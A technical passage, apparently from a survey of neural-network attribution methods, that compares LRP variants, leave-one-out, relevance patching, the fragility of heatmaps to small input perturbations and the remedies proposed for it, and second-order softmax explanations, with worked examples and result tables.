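AttnLRP scores best in every row, but its attention rules account for little of its lead over CP-LRP on ViT-B/16. In that test, AttnLRP used the γ rule in the linear layers and CP-LRP used the ε rule. When Achtibat and colleagues gave CP-LRP the γ rule as well, its score rose to 6.06.

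The large gap on Mixtral may also have other causes. Mixtral has a second softmax that chooses between groups of neurons, and its feed-forward layers multiply activations together. Flan-T5-XL has a simpler design, according to Achtibat and colleagues, and its gap is only 0.03. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that the original CP-LRP code had no special rule for the activation functions in feed-forward layers. Results labeled "CP-LRP" may therefore differ depending on how researchers handled those functions.

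These scores do not measure one advantage of AttnLRP, which is that researchers can use it to study how a model directs its attention. AttnLRP gives relevance to queries and keys, whereas CP-LRP assigns them zero by design.

### Leaving out one token

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, October 2025) raised two objections to AttnLRP. The first is that AttnLRP's product rule violates implementation invariance, the requirement that networks computing the same function receive the same attributions. The proof uses the product x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24.

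| Order of computation | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

In the top row, the rule first divides 24 equally between x₁x₂ and x₃, then divides the 12 for x₁x₂ equally between x₁ and x₂. In the bottom row, x₁ is a factor by itself, so it gets the larger share. AttnLRP's general rule for N factors would give each input 8, but only if the program treated the whole expression as one product.

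The same ambiguity occurs in linear attention, a variant without the softmax, because a program can compute QKᵀV as (QKᵀ)V or Q(KᵀV). You et al. built one network for each order, with identical weights. Both classified MNIST digits, reduced to 14 × 14 pixels, with 85% accuracy. AttnLRP's attributions for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79, while Integrated Gradients' attributions matched perfectly. Standard attention has a softmax between the two products, so a program cannot regroup them. The experiment confirms the flaw in the rule but doesn't show how much it distorts attributions in ordinary transformers.

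The other objection concerns accuracy. Leave-one-out, which is Occlusion-1 applied to tokens, requires a separate run for every token. You et al. tested how well each LRP variant predicts leave-one-out results. They fine-tuned BERT-base, a 12-layer language model, on SST and IMDB, hid each token in turn with the attention mask, and measured the change in the predicted class's logit.

They also removed tokens cumulatively and measured the gap between removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant first. The table gives this gap and the average correlation with leave-one-out.

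| Method | SST, correlation | SST, removal gap | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, removal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP predicts leave-one-out effects much better than AttnLRP on SST, but barely better on IMDB. AttnLRP has a slightly better removal gap on SST and CP-LRP has a slightly better one on IMDB, so neither method is better overall.

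The last row also raises doubts about leave-one-out as a standard. On IMDB, both LRP variants have about twice the removal gap of leave-one-out. Long reviews probably repeat the same opinion in several places, so removing any single word changes little. Occlusion-1 also did worse for larger groups of features in the tests by Ancona and colleagues. A low correlation with leave-one-out shows that AttnLRP is a poor substitute for it, but not that AttnLRP's attributions are wrong for every purpose.

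You et al. attribute the difference mainly to the softmax rule. If all the scores are large and similar, for example, the attention weights are nearly equal, and their derivatives are little help in predicting the effect of removing a token. On SST, switching individual layers to CP-LRP's treatment helped most around layers 6 and 10. This does not isolate the effect of the softmax rule, because CP-LRP also drops the equal split between weights and values. Testing the two changes separately would show which one matters.

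### Relevance patching

Researchers also use LRP to find circuits, small parts of a language model that produce a particular behavior. The direct method, activation patching, replaces the activation of one component with its activation on another prompt and measures the effect on the output. Because this takes a separate run for each component, a common shortcut called attribution patching estimates the effect by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with an LRP coefficient ρ, which is the component's relevance divided by its activation:

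estimated effect = (activation on the other prompt − original activation) · ρ.

The formula resembles DeepLIFT's multiplier times a difference from reference. But ρ depends only on the original prompt, so the estimates may not add up to the total change.

Like attribution patching, RelP needs two forward passes and one backward pass. It uses CP-LRP's rule for normalization layers and the ratio of output to input for activation functions. In models with gated feed-forward layers, which multiply two activations, it halves the gradient of the product to avoid counting it twice. RelP uses no special rule for attention, so its results support neither side of the dispute over attention weights.

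The test used sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both shortcuts with activation patching in eight models, using 100 pairs of prompts with the names swapped. The table shows the correlation with activation patching for four of the models, first for the gradient and then for RelP. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output.

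| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons across eight models. The exception was the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small, where the gradient was already accurate. This is stronger evidence than most tests of LRP provide, because activation patching measures the effect that RelP estimates. But RelP was least accurate on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, so its value for much larger models is uncertain.

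Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also searched for the circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. On new sentences, the circuits found with RelP reproduced the model's behavior about as well as those found with Integrated Gradients, which needed ten steps along its integration path.

### Rules for single operations

LRP software usually assigns a rule to each type of layer, so a new architecture often needs new code. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, December 2025) introduced DynamicLRP, which instead assigns rules to 47 basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. DynamicLRP follows the record of operations that deep-learning software already keeps for computing gradients.

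This record lacks some of the numbers LRP needs. For example, the derivative of a + b is 1 with respect to both terms, so the software does not store a and b, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP postpones the division by creating a placeholder, called a promise, and continues backward until it reaches stored values from which it can recompute a and b. It then divides the relevance and passes it on.

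Across 15 architectures for text, images and sound, the rules covered 31,440 of 31,465 recorded operations, or 99.92%. Coverage shows that the program can produce an attribution, but not that the attribution is accurate. For addition, Lee and Millan Arias describe a rule that divides relevance in proportion to absolute values. Bach and colleagues used this division in 2015 to show that conservation is not enough, because a term that lowers a sum can appear to raise it.

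To check accuracy, Lee and Millan Arias covered parts of images in order of relevance. On ViT-B/16, DynamicLRP scored 1.46, the same as AttnLRP, and was faster but used more memory (1.6 gigabytes against 0.96). On VGG16, it scored 1.77, compared with 1.69 for an established LRP library. In the SQuAD v2 test, the most relevant token was inside the correct answer for 93.70% of questions with RoBERTa-large and 95.06% with Flan-T5-large.

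For the ViT-B/16 test, the researchers skipped the softmax and passed relevance only through the final matrix multiplication of each attention block. The tie with AttnLRP is therefore consistent with the earlier finding that the softmax rule adds little on this model. Working with single operations also strengthens the implementation-invariance objection, since programmers can write the same function with different operations.

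### The backward pass as a game

The May 2026 paper *Playing the network backward* describes gradients and LRP in a common mathematical framework. It treats the backward pass as a two-player game that starts at the output. At each neuron, the current player either stops or moves to a neuron in the layer below, and moving along a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. An input's attribution depends on how often paths reach it on one player's turn minus how often they reach it on the other's, with each path weighted by the game's discounts.

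In one version, the network's weights determine the probabilities of the routes, and the players' best strategies reproduce the gradient. In the other, the players choose the routes, and a temperature parameter controls how widely they spread their choices. At a temperature of 1, this version reproduces the αβ rule in ReLU networks for any permitted α and β, whereas deep Taylor decomposition had justified only α = 1 and β = 0. But neither theory establishes which rule users should choose, and the paper acknowledges that a network's architecture does not determine a single game.

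For transformers, the framework holds the attention weights fixed and traces paths only through the values, as CP-LRP does. Its main practical contribution is a set of adjustments to the αβ rule. One lowers the temperature to concentrate relevance on the strongest paths, and another reduces the influence of noise-sensitive attention scores.

The researchers tested these adjustments with ViT-B/16 on 565 ImageNet photographs with exact object outlines. For placing relevance inside the object, the unadjusted rule scored 0.509 and the best adjusted version scored 0.711, compared with 0.644 for both AttnLRP and LRP with the γ rule. The researchers also tested faithfulness by replacing the most relevant pixels and measuring how much of the prediction remained. AttnLRP did better on this test, scoring 6.43 against 7.48 for the adjusted version (lower is better). They had chosen that version for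 its localization on separate validation images. A version chosen for faithfulness scored 6.78, still behind AttnLRP. Sharper heatmaps can evidently leave out background that the network uses.

The framework also compares the paths themselves instead of the heatmaps. When the researchers replaced ViT-B/16's weights with random numbers, the new distribution of paths differed from the original about as much as the distributions of two completely random networks differ from each other. The heatmaps from the unadjusted rule still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals, the highest of any method tested. The backward pass responds to the later layers, but much of that response disappears when the program adds up the paths to each pixel to produce the heatmap, which is all that most users see.

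## Altering the input to change the explanation

Randomizing a network's later layers can ruin its predictions but barely change an LRP heatmap. A heatmap can also change completely while the image looks the same and the prediction stays the same. Dombrowski and colleagues demonstrated this in 2019 with a photograph of a dog. They altered it too slightly for most viewers to notice, and the class probabilities hardly changed, but the new heatmap closely resembled the one for a photograph of a cat. In a second example, the new heatmap displayed the words "this explanation was manipulated".

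### A heatmap chosen in advance

The experiment tested six methods: the gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, LRP and Pattern Attribution, a variant of backpropagation that multiplies the weights by patterns learned from data. LRP used the zᴮ rule in the first layer and the z⁺ rule elsewhere. For each method, the researchers drew 100 pairs of ImageNet photographs. They took the heatmap of one photograph as the target and used an optimizer to search for a slightly altered version of the other photograph that would produce the same heatmap.

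VGG-16 gave every altered photograph the same label as the original, and the median change in the list of class probabilities was about 10⁻³. The new heatmaps closely matched their targets on three measures of similarity, including SSIM and the ordinary correlation, though the paper presents these results only as box plots. The gradient's heatmaps were about as easy to manipulate on three other ImageNet networks, and LRP's could also be changed on CIFAR10.

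DeepLIFT was not among the six, but Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, had already altered its heatmaps under the Rescale rule, along with those of the gradient and Integrated Gradients. They used 512 ImageNet photographs and required only that the predicted label stay the same. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three to manipulate.

Their control condition may matter more to ordinary users, who rarely face an attacker. They randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels were still in the top 1,000 afterward, but the overall shape of the heatmaps changed little. Users can therefore trust the broad region that a heatmap highlights more than its individual pixels.

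### Surfaces of constant score

The inputs that receive the same score form a surface, or with two features, a curve like a contour line on a map. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface because the score doesn't change along it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction a lot without changing the score.

The two-hidden-unit network from earlier sections has such a bend:

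h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  y = 2h₁ + h₂.

The contour y = 5 follows the line 3x₁ − x₂ = 5 up to the point (2.5, 2.5), where h₁ switches off, and then continues along x₁ + x₂ = 5. The inputs (2.49, 2.47) and (2.49, 2.51) lie on either side of this corner. They differ by 0.04 in one feature and both score exactly 5, but the gradient is (3, −1) at the first and (1, 1) at the second, a change in direction of 63 degrees. The attributions, with a reference of (0, 0) for DeepLIFT, are as follows.

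| Method | At (2.49, 2.47) | At (2.49, 2.51) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, LRP proportional rule, DeepLIFT Rescale | (7.47, −2.47) | (2.49, 2.51) |
| DeepLIFT RevealCancel | (5.00, 0.00) | (4.98, 0.02) |
| LRP z⁺ rule | (2.53, 2.47) | (2.49, 2.51) |

Every pair sums to 5, so checking completeness would not reveal the jump. The z⁺ rule avoids it because h₁ has only just switched on at the first point and has a relevance of 0.04 to pass down. The proportional rule turns the same 0.04 into 4.98 and −4.94, because the inputs to h₁ almost cancel. But a rule that is steady at one corner can still be manipulated in a deep network, as Dombrowski and colleagues showed with the z⁺ rule.

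Sarpong and Commey describe attributions in ReLU networks as piecewise constant. This is true of the gradient, but gradient × input varies within a linear region, in proportion to the input.

### A bound on the turn

Curvature measures how fast the perpendicular direction turns as one moves along a surface. On a circle of radius r it is 1/r, so a step of length r turns the perpendicular by one radian, about 57 degrees. A surface in many dimensions has several principal curvatures, one for each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, for two inputs p and q on the same constant-score surface,

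‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(p, q) ≤ β · C · d(p, q).

Here n is the gradient scaled to length 1, λ_max is the principal curvature with the largest absolute value in the neighborhood, and d(p, q) is the length of the shortest path from p to q along the surface. The number C depends on the network's weights, and β sets how sharply the network's nonlinearities bend. The gradient's direction can therefore change between p and q by at most the greatest curvature times the distance between them along the surface.

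That distance can greatly exceed the straight-line distance if the surface folds back on itself, so two nearly identical images can be far apart along the surface. The bound is infinite for ReLU networks because of their sharp corners. The theorem also assumes that the gradient does not come close to zero, and it covers only the gradient, though Dombrowski and colleagues expected something similar to hold for LRP based on their experiments. Because the bound is an upper limit, high curvature makes a large change possible but does not prove that one exists nearby.

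Images also have so many features that invisible changes to each one can add up to a large change inside the network. Ghorbani and colleagues consider a score that depends on a single weighted sum w·x. Moving every feature by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by ε times the total absolute weight. If w has length 1 and equal entries, the increase is ε√d for d features, or about 388ε for a color image of 224 × 224 pixels. In this model, however, the gradient always points along w, so a heatmap scaled to a fixed total would not change. Changing the scaled heatmap takes at least two units that respond to different directions, like h₁ and h₂.

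### Is the method at fault?

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the gradient heatmaps are correct, because the gradient accurately measures the network's sensitivity at both the original and the altered image. In the two-unit example, (3, −1) and (1, 1) are the exact slopes at the two points. The network responds differently to small changes at each, and an explanation that stayed the same would not show that difference.

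Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, tested the same idea with text. They trained a model to pick out about 20% of the words in a film review and classify the review from those words alone, so anyone could see which words it had used. They then searched for near-synonyms that would change the selection but not the predicted label. The model used an entirely different set of words in 31.8% of the reviews when they replaced about 10% of the words, and in 50.5% when they replaced 20%. For those reviews, an attribution method that gave the original and altered versions similar scores would have been wrong about which words the model used.

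The model's all-or-nothing selection may make it less stable than an ordinary classifier, so the percentages probably don't apply to one. Ju and colleagues also stress that giving two inputs the same label is weak evidence of similar reasoning, because a two-class model that guessed at random would do so half the time. That objection is weaker against the 2019 experiment, which kept the probabilities of all 1,000 classes nearly constant. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) likewise argues that a robustness test should consider how similar the outputs are, not just the inputs. The manipulated photographs were similar to the originals in both respects.

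The defense is also weaker for LRP. A gradient can be checked against the slope of the network's score, but the z⁺ rule doesn't compute that slope, so there is no comparable quantity that both of its heatmaps show correctly.

Even a correct gradient has limited use if it holds only in a tiny neighborhood. A doctor looking at a heatmap of a scan probably wants to know what the network relies on in scans like this one, and a slope that reverses after an invisible change does not show that. The problem comes from extending a linear description beyond the region where it holds, not from adding up the contributions. If the scores were exactly linear, as in the three-class example, the gradient of a logit would be the same everywhere, and altering the input could not change it. An attacker would have to alter the model instead, as *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) does.

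### Explaining a smoother copy

Since the bound grows with β, Dombrowski and colleagues proposed computing the heatmap from a copy of the network with rounded corners. The copy has the same weights but replaces each ReLU with the softplus function,

softplus(t) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βt)),

which approaches the ReLU as β grows. The original network still makes the prediction. With β around 1, the manipulated photographs got back roughly their original heatmaps, for all six methods. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed heatmaps were also much less successful.

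For a single ReLU unit, smoothing with softplus gives the same gradient as averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. SmoothGrad, an older technique, does this averaging and typically needs 10 to 50 passes through the network. The softplus copy of the network needs only one pass, and in deeper networks the two methods produce similar-looking maps.

However, the heatmap now describes a different function. With β = 1, the gradient of the two-unit network is about (2.00, −0.02) at the first point and (1.98, 0.00) at the second. These gradients are very stable and close to the average of (3, −1) and (1, 1), so they summarize the neighborhood fairly well. But they describe each input poorly. They make x₂ look almost irrelevant at both points, when raising x₂ lowers the score at one and raises it at the other.

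The two networks can differ greatly. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) replaced the ReLUs of a trained ResNet-50 with a smoother function, and its accuracy on their ten-class dataset fell from 77% to 10%. The heatmaps became almost impossible to manipulate, but they explained a network that now classified no better than chance.

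### Training a smoother network

Smoothing the network during training avoids this mismatch, because the heatmap then describes the same network that makes the prediction. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, based this approach on a more general bound, which does not require the score to stay constant:

‖∇g(x) − ∇g(x′)‖ ≤ H* · L.

H* is the largest size of the score's Hessian, and L is the length of any path from x to x′. The weights and the second derivative of the nonlinearity limit the Hessian's size. For softplus, this derivative is at most β/4. This suggests three remedies: weight decay, which penalizes large weights; softplus units; and a direct penalty on the Hessian, which the team estimated from random directions to save time.

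They tried these measures on a small convolutional network for CIFAR10. The table shows the average correlation between gradient heatmaps before and after adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range. Each row adds to or strengthens the measures in the row above.

| Training | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no weight decay | 85.75% | 0.32 |
| With weight decay | 88.63% | 0.45 |
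| With softplus (β = 10) | 88.84% | 0.49 |
| With a mild Hessian penalty | 88.24% | 0.73 |
| With a strong Hessian penalty | 82.72% | 0.90 |

Much of the improvement therefore came without loss of accuracy, which fell only when the penalty was strong. But the experiment used random noise, so it did not test resistance to deliberate manipulation. The theoretical bound correctly identifies what to reduce, but it is far too loose to guarantee such resistance. If all six layers had the average weight size of the softplus network without a Hessian penalty, the bound on the Hessian's size would be about 10¹³, while the measured value was about 92.

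LRP with the z⁺ rule began at a correlation of 0.91 and rose to 0.98 in the network with the mild penalty. This high correlation is only partly a strength, because the rule's heatmaps also hardly change when the class changes, and a heatmap that never changed would score 1.

Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, penalized the largest curvature of the training loss instead of the score's whole Hessian, and reported more stable attributions without a significant loss of accuracy. They also proved that SmoothGrad's heatmap changes by at most 2F/σ² per unit of distance, where F is the largest absolute score and σ is the noise level. More noise therefore makes the heatmap more stable, but SmoothGrad then averages over inputs less like the one being explained. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses random noise to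 guarantee that no change to the image below a certified size can alter the certified heatmap.

### Robustness in 2026

The 2026 study by Mehrpanah and colleagues compares most of these remedies under deliberate manipulation. They trained ResNet-50 and the image transformer ViT-B/16 from scratch on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. For each image, they searched for the small change that turned the gradient the furthest while keeping the prediction similar. They measured sensitivity as the distance between the gradients before and after the change, with both scaled to length 1, so 0 means no change in direction and 2 means a complete reversal.

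| Approach | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Smoother function, after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Smoother function, during training | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Penalty on large input gradients | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

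A sensitivity of 0.61 corresponds to a turn of about 35 degrees, and 0.10 to about 6. The penalty gave the best accuracy but made training take about four times as long. Taking larger training steps did almost as well without the slowdown. Large steps make it hard for training to settle where the loss curves sharply as a function of the weights. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove, under idealized assumptions, that this also lowers the loss's curvature as a function of the input. For the transformer, they had to keep the steps in the final classification layer small to prevent training from diverging.

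These results suggest that the fragility is more a consequence of how people train neural networks than a fixed property of them. But Imagenette is small, and the team has not yet tested pretrained transformers or the full ImageNet. They also explained log-probabilities, so their sensitivities include the curvature of the softmax as well as that of the logits.

The gains often did not carry over to heatmaps built from a transformer's attention weights. Larger training steps tend to concentrate attention on fewer tokens, so a small change in the image can move more of it to other tokens. Replacing the softmax in the attention layers with an unnormalized function restored the gains in some versions, but the modified network cannot reuse the weights of existing pretrained transformers.

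## The second-order term of the softmax

Training can make a network's logits smoother, but the softmax makes the probabilities nonlinear even when every logit is exactly linear. Singla and colleagues derived a formula for the curvature that the softmax adds, and used it to work out when that curvature can be left out of an explanation.

### A formula for the curvature

The formula concerns the loss −log p_t, where t is the chosen class. Inside a linear region of a ReLU network, the logits are z = Wᵀx + b, where column k of W is the gradient of logit k. Differentiating the loss twice gives its Hessian:

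1. The slope of the loss with respect to logit k is p_k − y_k, where y_k is 1 for class t and 0 for every other class. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the input is g = W(p − y).
2. Within the region, W and y are constant, so only p changes as the input moves. The derivative of p_k is p_k(1 − p_k) with respect to its own logit and −p_k·p_j with respect to another logit z_j. These derivatives form the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

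The Hessian is therefore

H = W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ.

The class t does not appear in this formula because the losses for two classes differ only by the difference between their logits, which is linear and so has no curvature.

The middle matrix is a covariance, as *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) points out. If a small step v in the input changes each logit k by u_k, then

vᵀHv = Σ p_k·u_k² − (Σ p_k·u_k)².

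The right-hand side is the variance of the logit changes, with each class weighted by its probability. The curvature is large when the logits of likely classes change by very different amounts, and zero when all the logits change by the same amount. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* uses the same formula for derivatives with respect to the network's weights. The formula is only approximate there, because a network with several layers multiplies weights together, so its logits are not linear in them.

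Because a variance cannot be negative, the loss is convex and log p_t is concave inside a linear region. So when the reference and the input lie in the same region, a first-order estimate of the rise in log p_t is never too high if it uses the gradient at the input, and never too low if it uses the gradient at the reference.

For a color image of 224 × 224 pixels, H has about 22.7 billion entries. Singla and colleagues avoid storing them by working with a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix that has the same nonzero eigenvalues as H and one row per ImageNet class. The computation takes about 4.2 seconds for a ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues later used the formula to compute the curvature they penalized during training.

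### When the gradient is enough

Singla and colleagues explain a prediction by finding the change Δ that raises the loss most, minus a penalty on its size:

gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ − λ‖Δ‖².

The first-order version omits the middle term. The solutions are

Δ₁ = g / (2λ) without the Hessian,  Δ₂ = (2λI − H)⁻¹ g with it.

The penalty λ must exceed half the largest eigenvalue of H, or the second-order term could grow faster than the penalty. Unlike LRP and DeepLIFT, which divide up a score, this method produces a heatmap of the relative sizes of the entries of Δ, so only the direction of Δ matters.

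The two directions agree if multiplying g by H only rescales it. Singla and colleagues proved that this nearly holds when the network is confident and there are many classes. They assume that each of the C − 1 other classes has the same tiny probability ε. Ignoring terms in ε², the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ then has one eigenvalue of Cε, C − 2 eigenvalues of ε and one of zero. With 1,000 classes, the largest is 1,000 times the next. Its eigenvector is proportional to (1 − C, 1, …, 1), which is also the direction of p − y. Multiplying by W turns p − y into the gradient, so

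H ≈ ggᵀ / (ε(C − 1)),

a matrix with a single direction, that of g.

Equal probabilities for the other classes are unrealistic. A network that recognizes a tabby cat will usually rate other cats above trucks. However, the formula can be rearranged without this assumption. Let w be the weighted contrast from the discussion of class corrections, which is the gradient of the target's logit minus the probability-weighted average of its rivals' gradients. Let R be the covariance of the rivals' gradients under the same weights. Then, exactly,

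H = p_t(1 − p_t)·wwᵀ + (1 − p_t)·R.

The first part has only the gradient's direction, since g = −(1 − p_t)w. The second part measures how much the rivals differ from one another, and only this part can make the explanation's direction differ from the gradient's.

With two classes there is only one rival, so R is zero and the two explanations have the same direction at any confidence. Singla and colleagues left the case of few classes open, and this settles it for two. With many equally likely rivals, R usually spreads over so many directions that none is strong, though a few can be if the classes fall into distinct groups. High confidence shrinks both parts of H through the factor 1 − p_t, so it does not align H with g, but it does make H small compared with the penalty, which also brings Δ₂ closer to Δ₁.

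### The test on ImageNet

Singla and colleagues checked the theorem on a trained ResNet-50 by computing both explanations for 1,000 random ImageNet validation images. They scaled Δ₁ and Δ₂ to the same length and plotted the distance between them against the network's confidence. The two were nearly the same at high confidence but often differed clearly at low confidence. The pattern was similar for SE-ResNet-50, which has curved logits because it contains sigmoid units.

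The agreement at high confidence supports the practical conclusion, but not necessarily the reason given for it. The researchers set λ to 10 plus half the largest eigenvalue of H. If that eigenvalue is far below 20, the penalty dominates, and Δ₂ is almost parallel to Δ₁ regardless of the directions in H. In a separate simulation, the single-direction approximation quickly became accurate as confidence and the number of classes grew. But the simulated model had random weights, so its classes did not form groups as real classes do.

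Singla and colleagues conjectured that the second-order explanation is more faithful to the network for low-confidence images, but they compared the heatmaps only by eye. In *H-Sets*, Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026) measured faithfulness by replacing the highest-ranked pixels and recording how much accuracy fell. They tested four networks on ImageNet and on photographs of birds, and in all eight combinations the first- and second-order versions had the same average score to two decimal places. This agrees with the theorem, but they used only correctly classified images, which tend to be high-confidence, so the conjecture about low-confidence images remains untested.

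Integrated Gradients, which uses only first derivatives, scored higher than both versions in seven of the eight combinations.

### The error in the three-class example

The theorem compares two explanations at one input. It does not measure how well either accounts for the change from a reference, as completeness requires. The three-class example, with logits 2x₁ + x₂, 2x₁ and 0, shows how different these questions are. In it, log p₁ rises by 0.750 from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

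At the input, the Hessian of the loss is

```
H = | 0.136  0.050 |
    | 0.050  0.208 |
```

The second-order term adds half the sum of these entries, 0.221, to the first-order total of 0.365. The table divides the off-diagonal part equally between the two features.

| Estimate of the rise in log p₁ | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the input | 0.070 | 0.295 | 0.365 |
| Gradient and Hessian at the input | 0.163 | 0.423 | 0.586 |
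| Gradient at the reference | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| Gradient and Hessian at the reference | 0.111 | 0.444 | 0.556 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.287 | 0.463 | 0.750 |

Adding the Hessian term brings both gradient totals closer to the true rise, but the error is still more than a fifth of that rise. A third-order term at the input would bring the total to 0.699.

The shortfall grows as the prediction becomes more confident. At (5, 5), the probability of class 1 is 0.993 and log p₁ has risen by 1.092. The gradient at the input accounts for 0.033 of this rise, and adding the Hessian term brings the total to only 0.117. Only one other class still has a noticeable probability, so the first- and second-order explanations point in almost the same direction, and both attribute almost nothing to x₁. Integrated Gradients assigns about 0.31 to x₁ and 0.78 to x₂, because x₁ helped to rule out class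 3 earlier on the path. A first-order explanation can therefore be enough to describe small changes around a confident prediction without explaining how that prediction differs from the reference.

Second derivatives can also be added up along a path, a method that Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee introduced as Integrated Hessians in *Explaining Explanations* (2020). *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) describes it as applying Integrated Gradients twice, first to the output and then to each resulting attribution. This gives a score for every pair of features, including each feature paired with itself. According to Sarpong and Commey, these scores sum to the change in the output if the function is twice differentiable.

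For log p₁ at (1, 1), the method attributes about 0.323 to x₁ alone, 0.499 to x₂ alone and −0.073 to their interaction. The negative interaction means each feature raises log p₁ less when the other is present. The logits contain no interaction between x₁ and x₂, so this effect comes entirely from the softmax.

### Interactions hidden by the kinks

Singla and colleagues ignore the boundaries between linear regions because a random input almost never lies exactly on one, but inputs can lie very close to them. In *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) measured the distance from inputs to these boundaries in a four-layer MNIST network with 98% accuracy. All 10,000 test images lay in different regions, and the median distance to the nearest boundary was 0.0006. Training the network to have larger regions increased the median distance to 0.0092 without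 loss of accuracy. The closed-form Hessian describes the softmax exactly within these distances, but a useful explanation usually covers larger changes to the input.

When the logits are themselves curved, the Hessian of the loss has another term:

W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ + Σ (p_k − y_k)·∇²z_k.

In a ReLU network, ∇²z_k is zero everywhere except at the kinks, where it does not exist. Features can still interact in a logit, as the two inputs of ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) did in the discussion of DeepLIFT.

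Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothHess*, recover such interactions by blurring the network's output. They replace f(x) with its average over random displacements δ, drawn from a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ. SmoothGrad gives the gradient of this blurred function. Averaging the Hessian in the same way would only average zeros, so Torop and colleagues use a version of Stein's lemma, a result from statistics, to obtain it from gradients:

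SmoothHess(x) = average of Σ⁻¹ δ ∇f(x + δ)ᵀ.

A program draws displacements, computes the gradient at each displaced input, multiplies it by the displacement and averages the results. An entry of the matrix is large if changing one feature tends to change the slope for another. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (0.5, 0.5), which is on the kink, the interaction is 0.28/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of each displacement. The interaction is 2.8 for σ = 0.1 and 0.56 for σ = 0.5, so it depends on the size of the neighborhood the user chooses.

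Replacing every ReLU with softplus also produces a Hessian, but gives less control over the neighborhood. Torop and colleagues trained a network to output Kx₁x₂, with K equal to 5, 3, 12 and −10 in the four quadrants. The average interaction at the origin is 2.5. SmoothHess came close to this value at all but the smallest noise levels, whereas the softplus version matched it only over a narrow range of smoothing values.

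They then tested how well each approximation predicts a class's logit within a distance of 1 from an image. The table shows the mean squared error for a five-layer MNIST network and a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR10.

| Approximation | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.067 | 5.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.00039 | 0.49 |
| Softplus gradient and Hessian | 0.000081 | 0.25 |
| SmoothGrad and SmoothHess | 0.000067 | 0.12 |

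Adding SmoothHess to SmoothGrad reduces the error by a factor of about six on MNIST and four on CIFAR10. But replacing the plain gradient with SmoothGrad, which is still a first-order method, reduces it more, by factors of about 170 and 10. Much of the apparent failure of linear explanations in this test comes from using the slope at a single point instead of the average slope over the neighborhood.

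The second-order approximation was also slightly better at finding small changes to an image that alter its predicted class. On CIFAR10, its changes of length 0.2 left the prediction intact for 38.5% of images, compared with 42.0% for SmoothGrad. At length 1, SmoothGrad did better, leaving 0.0% intact compared with 4.5% for the second-order approximation, perhaps because a quadratic function no longer described the network well over that distance.

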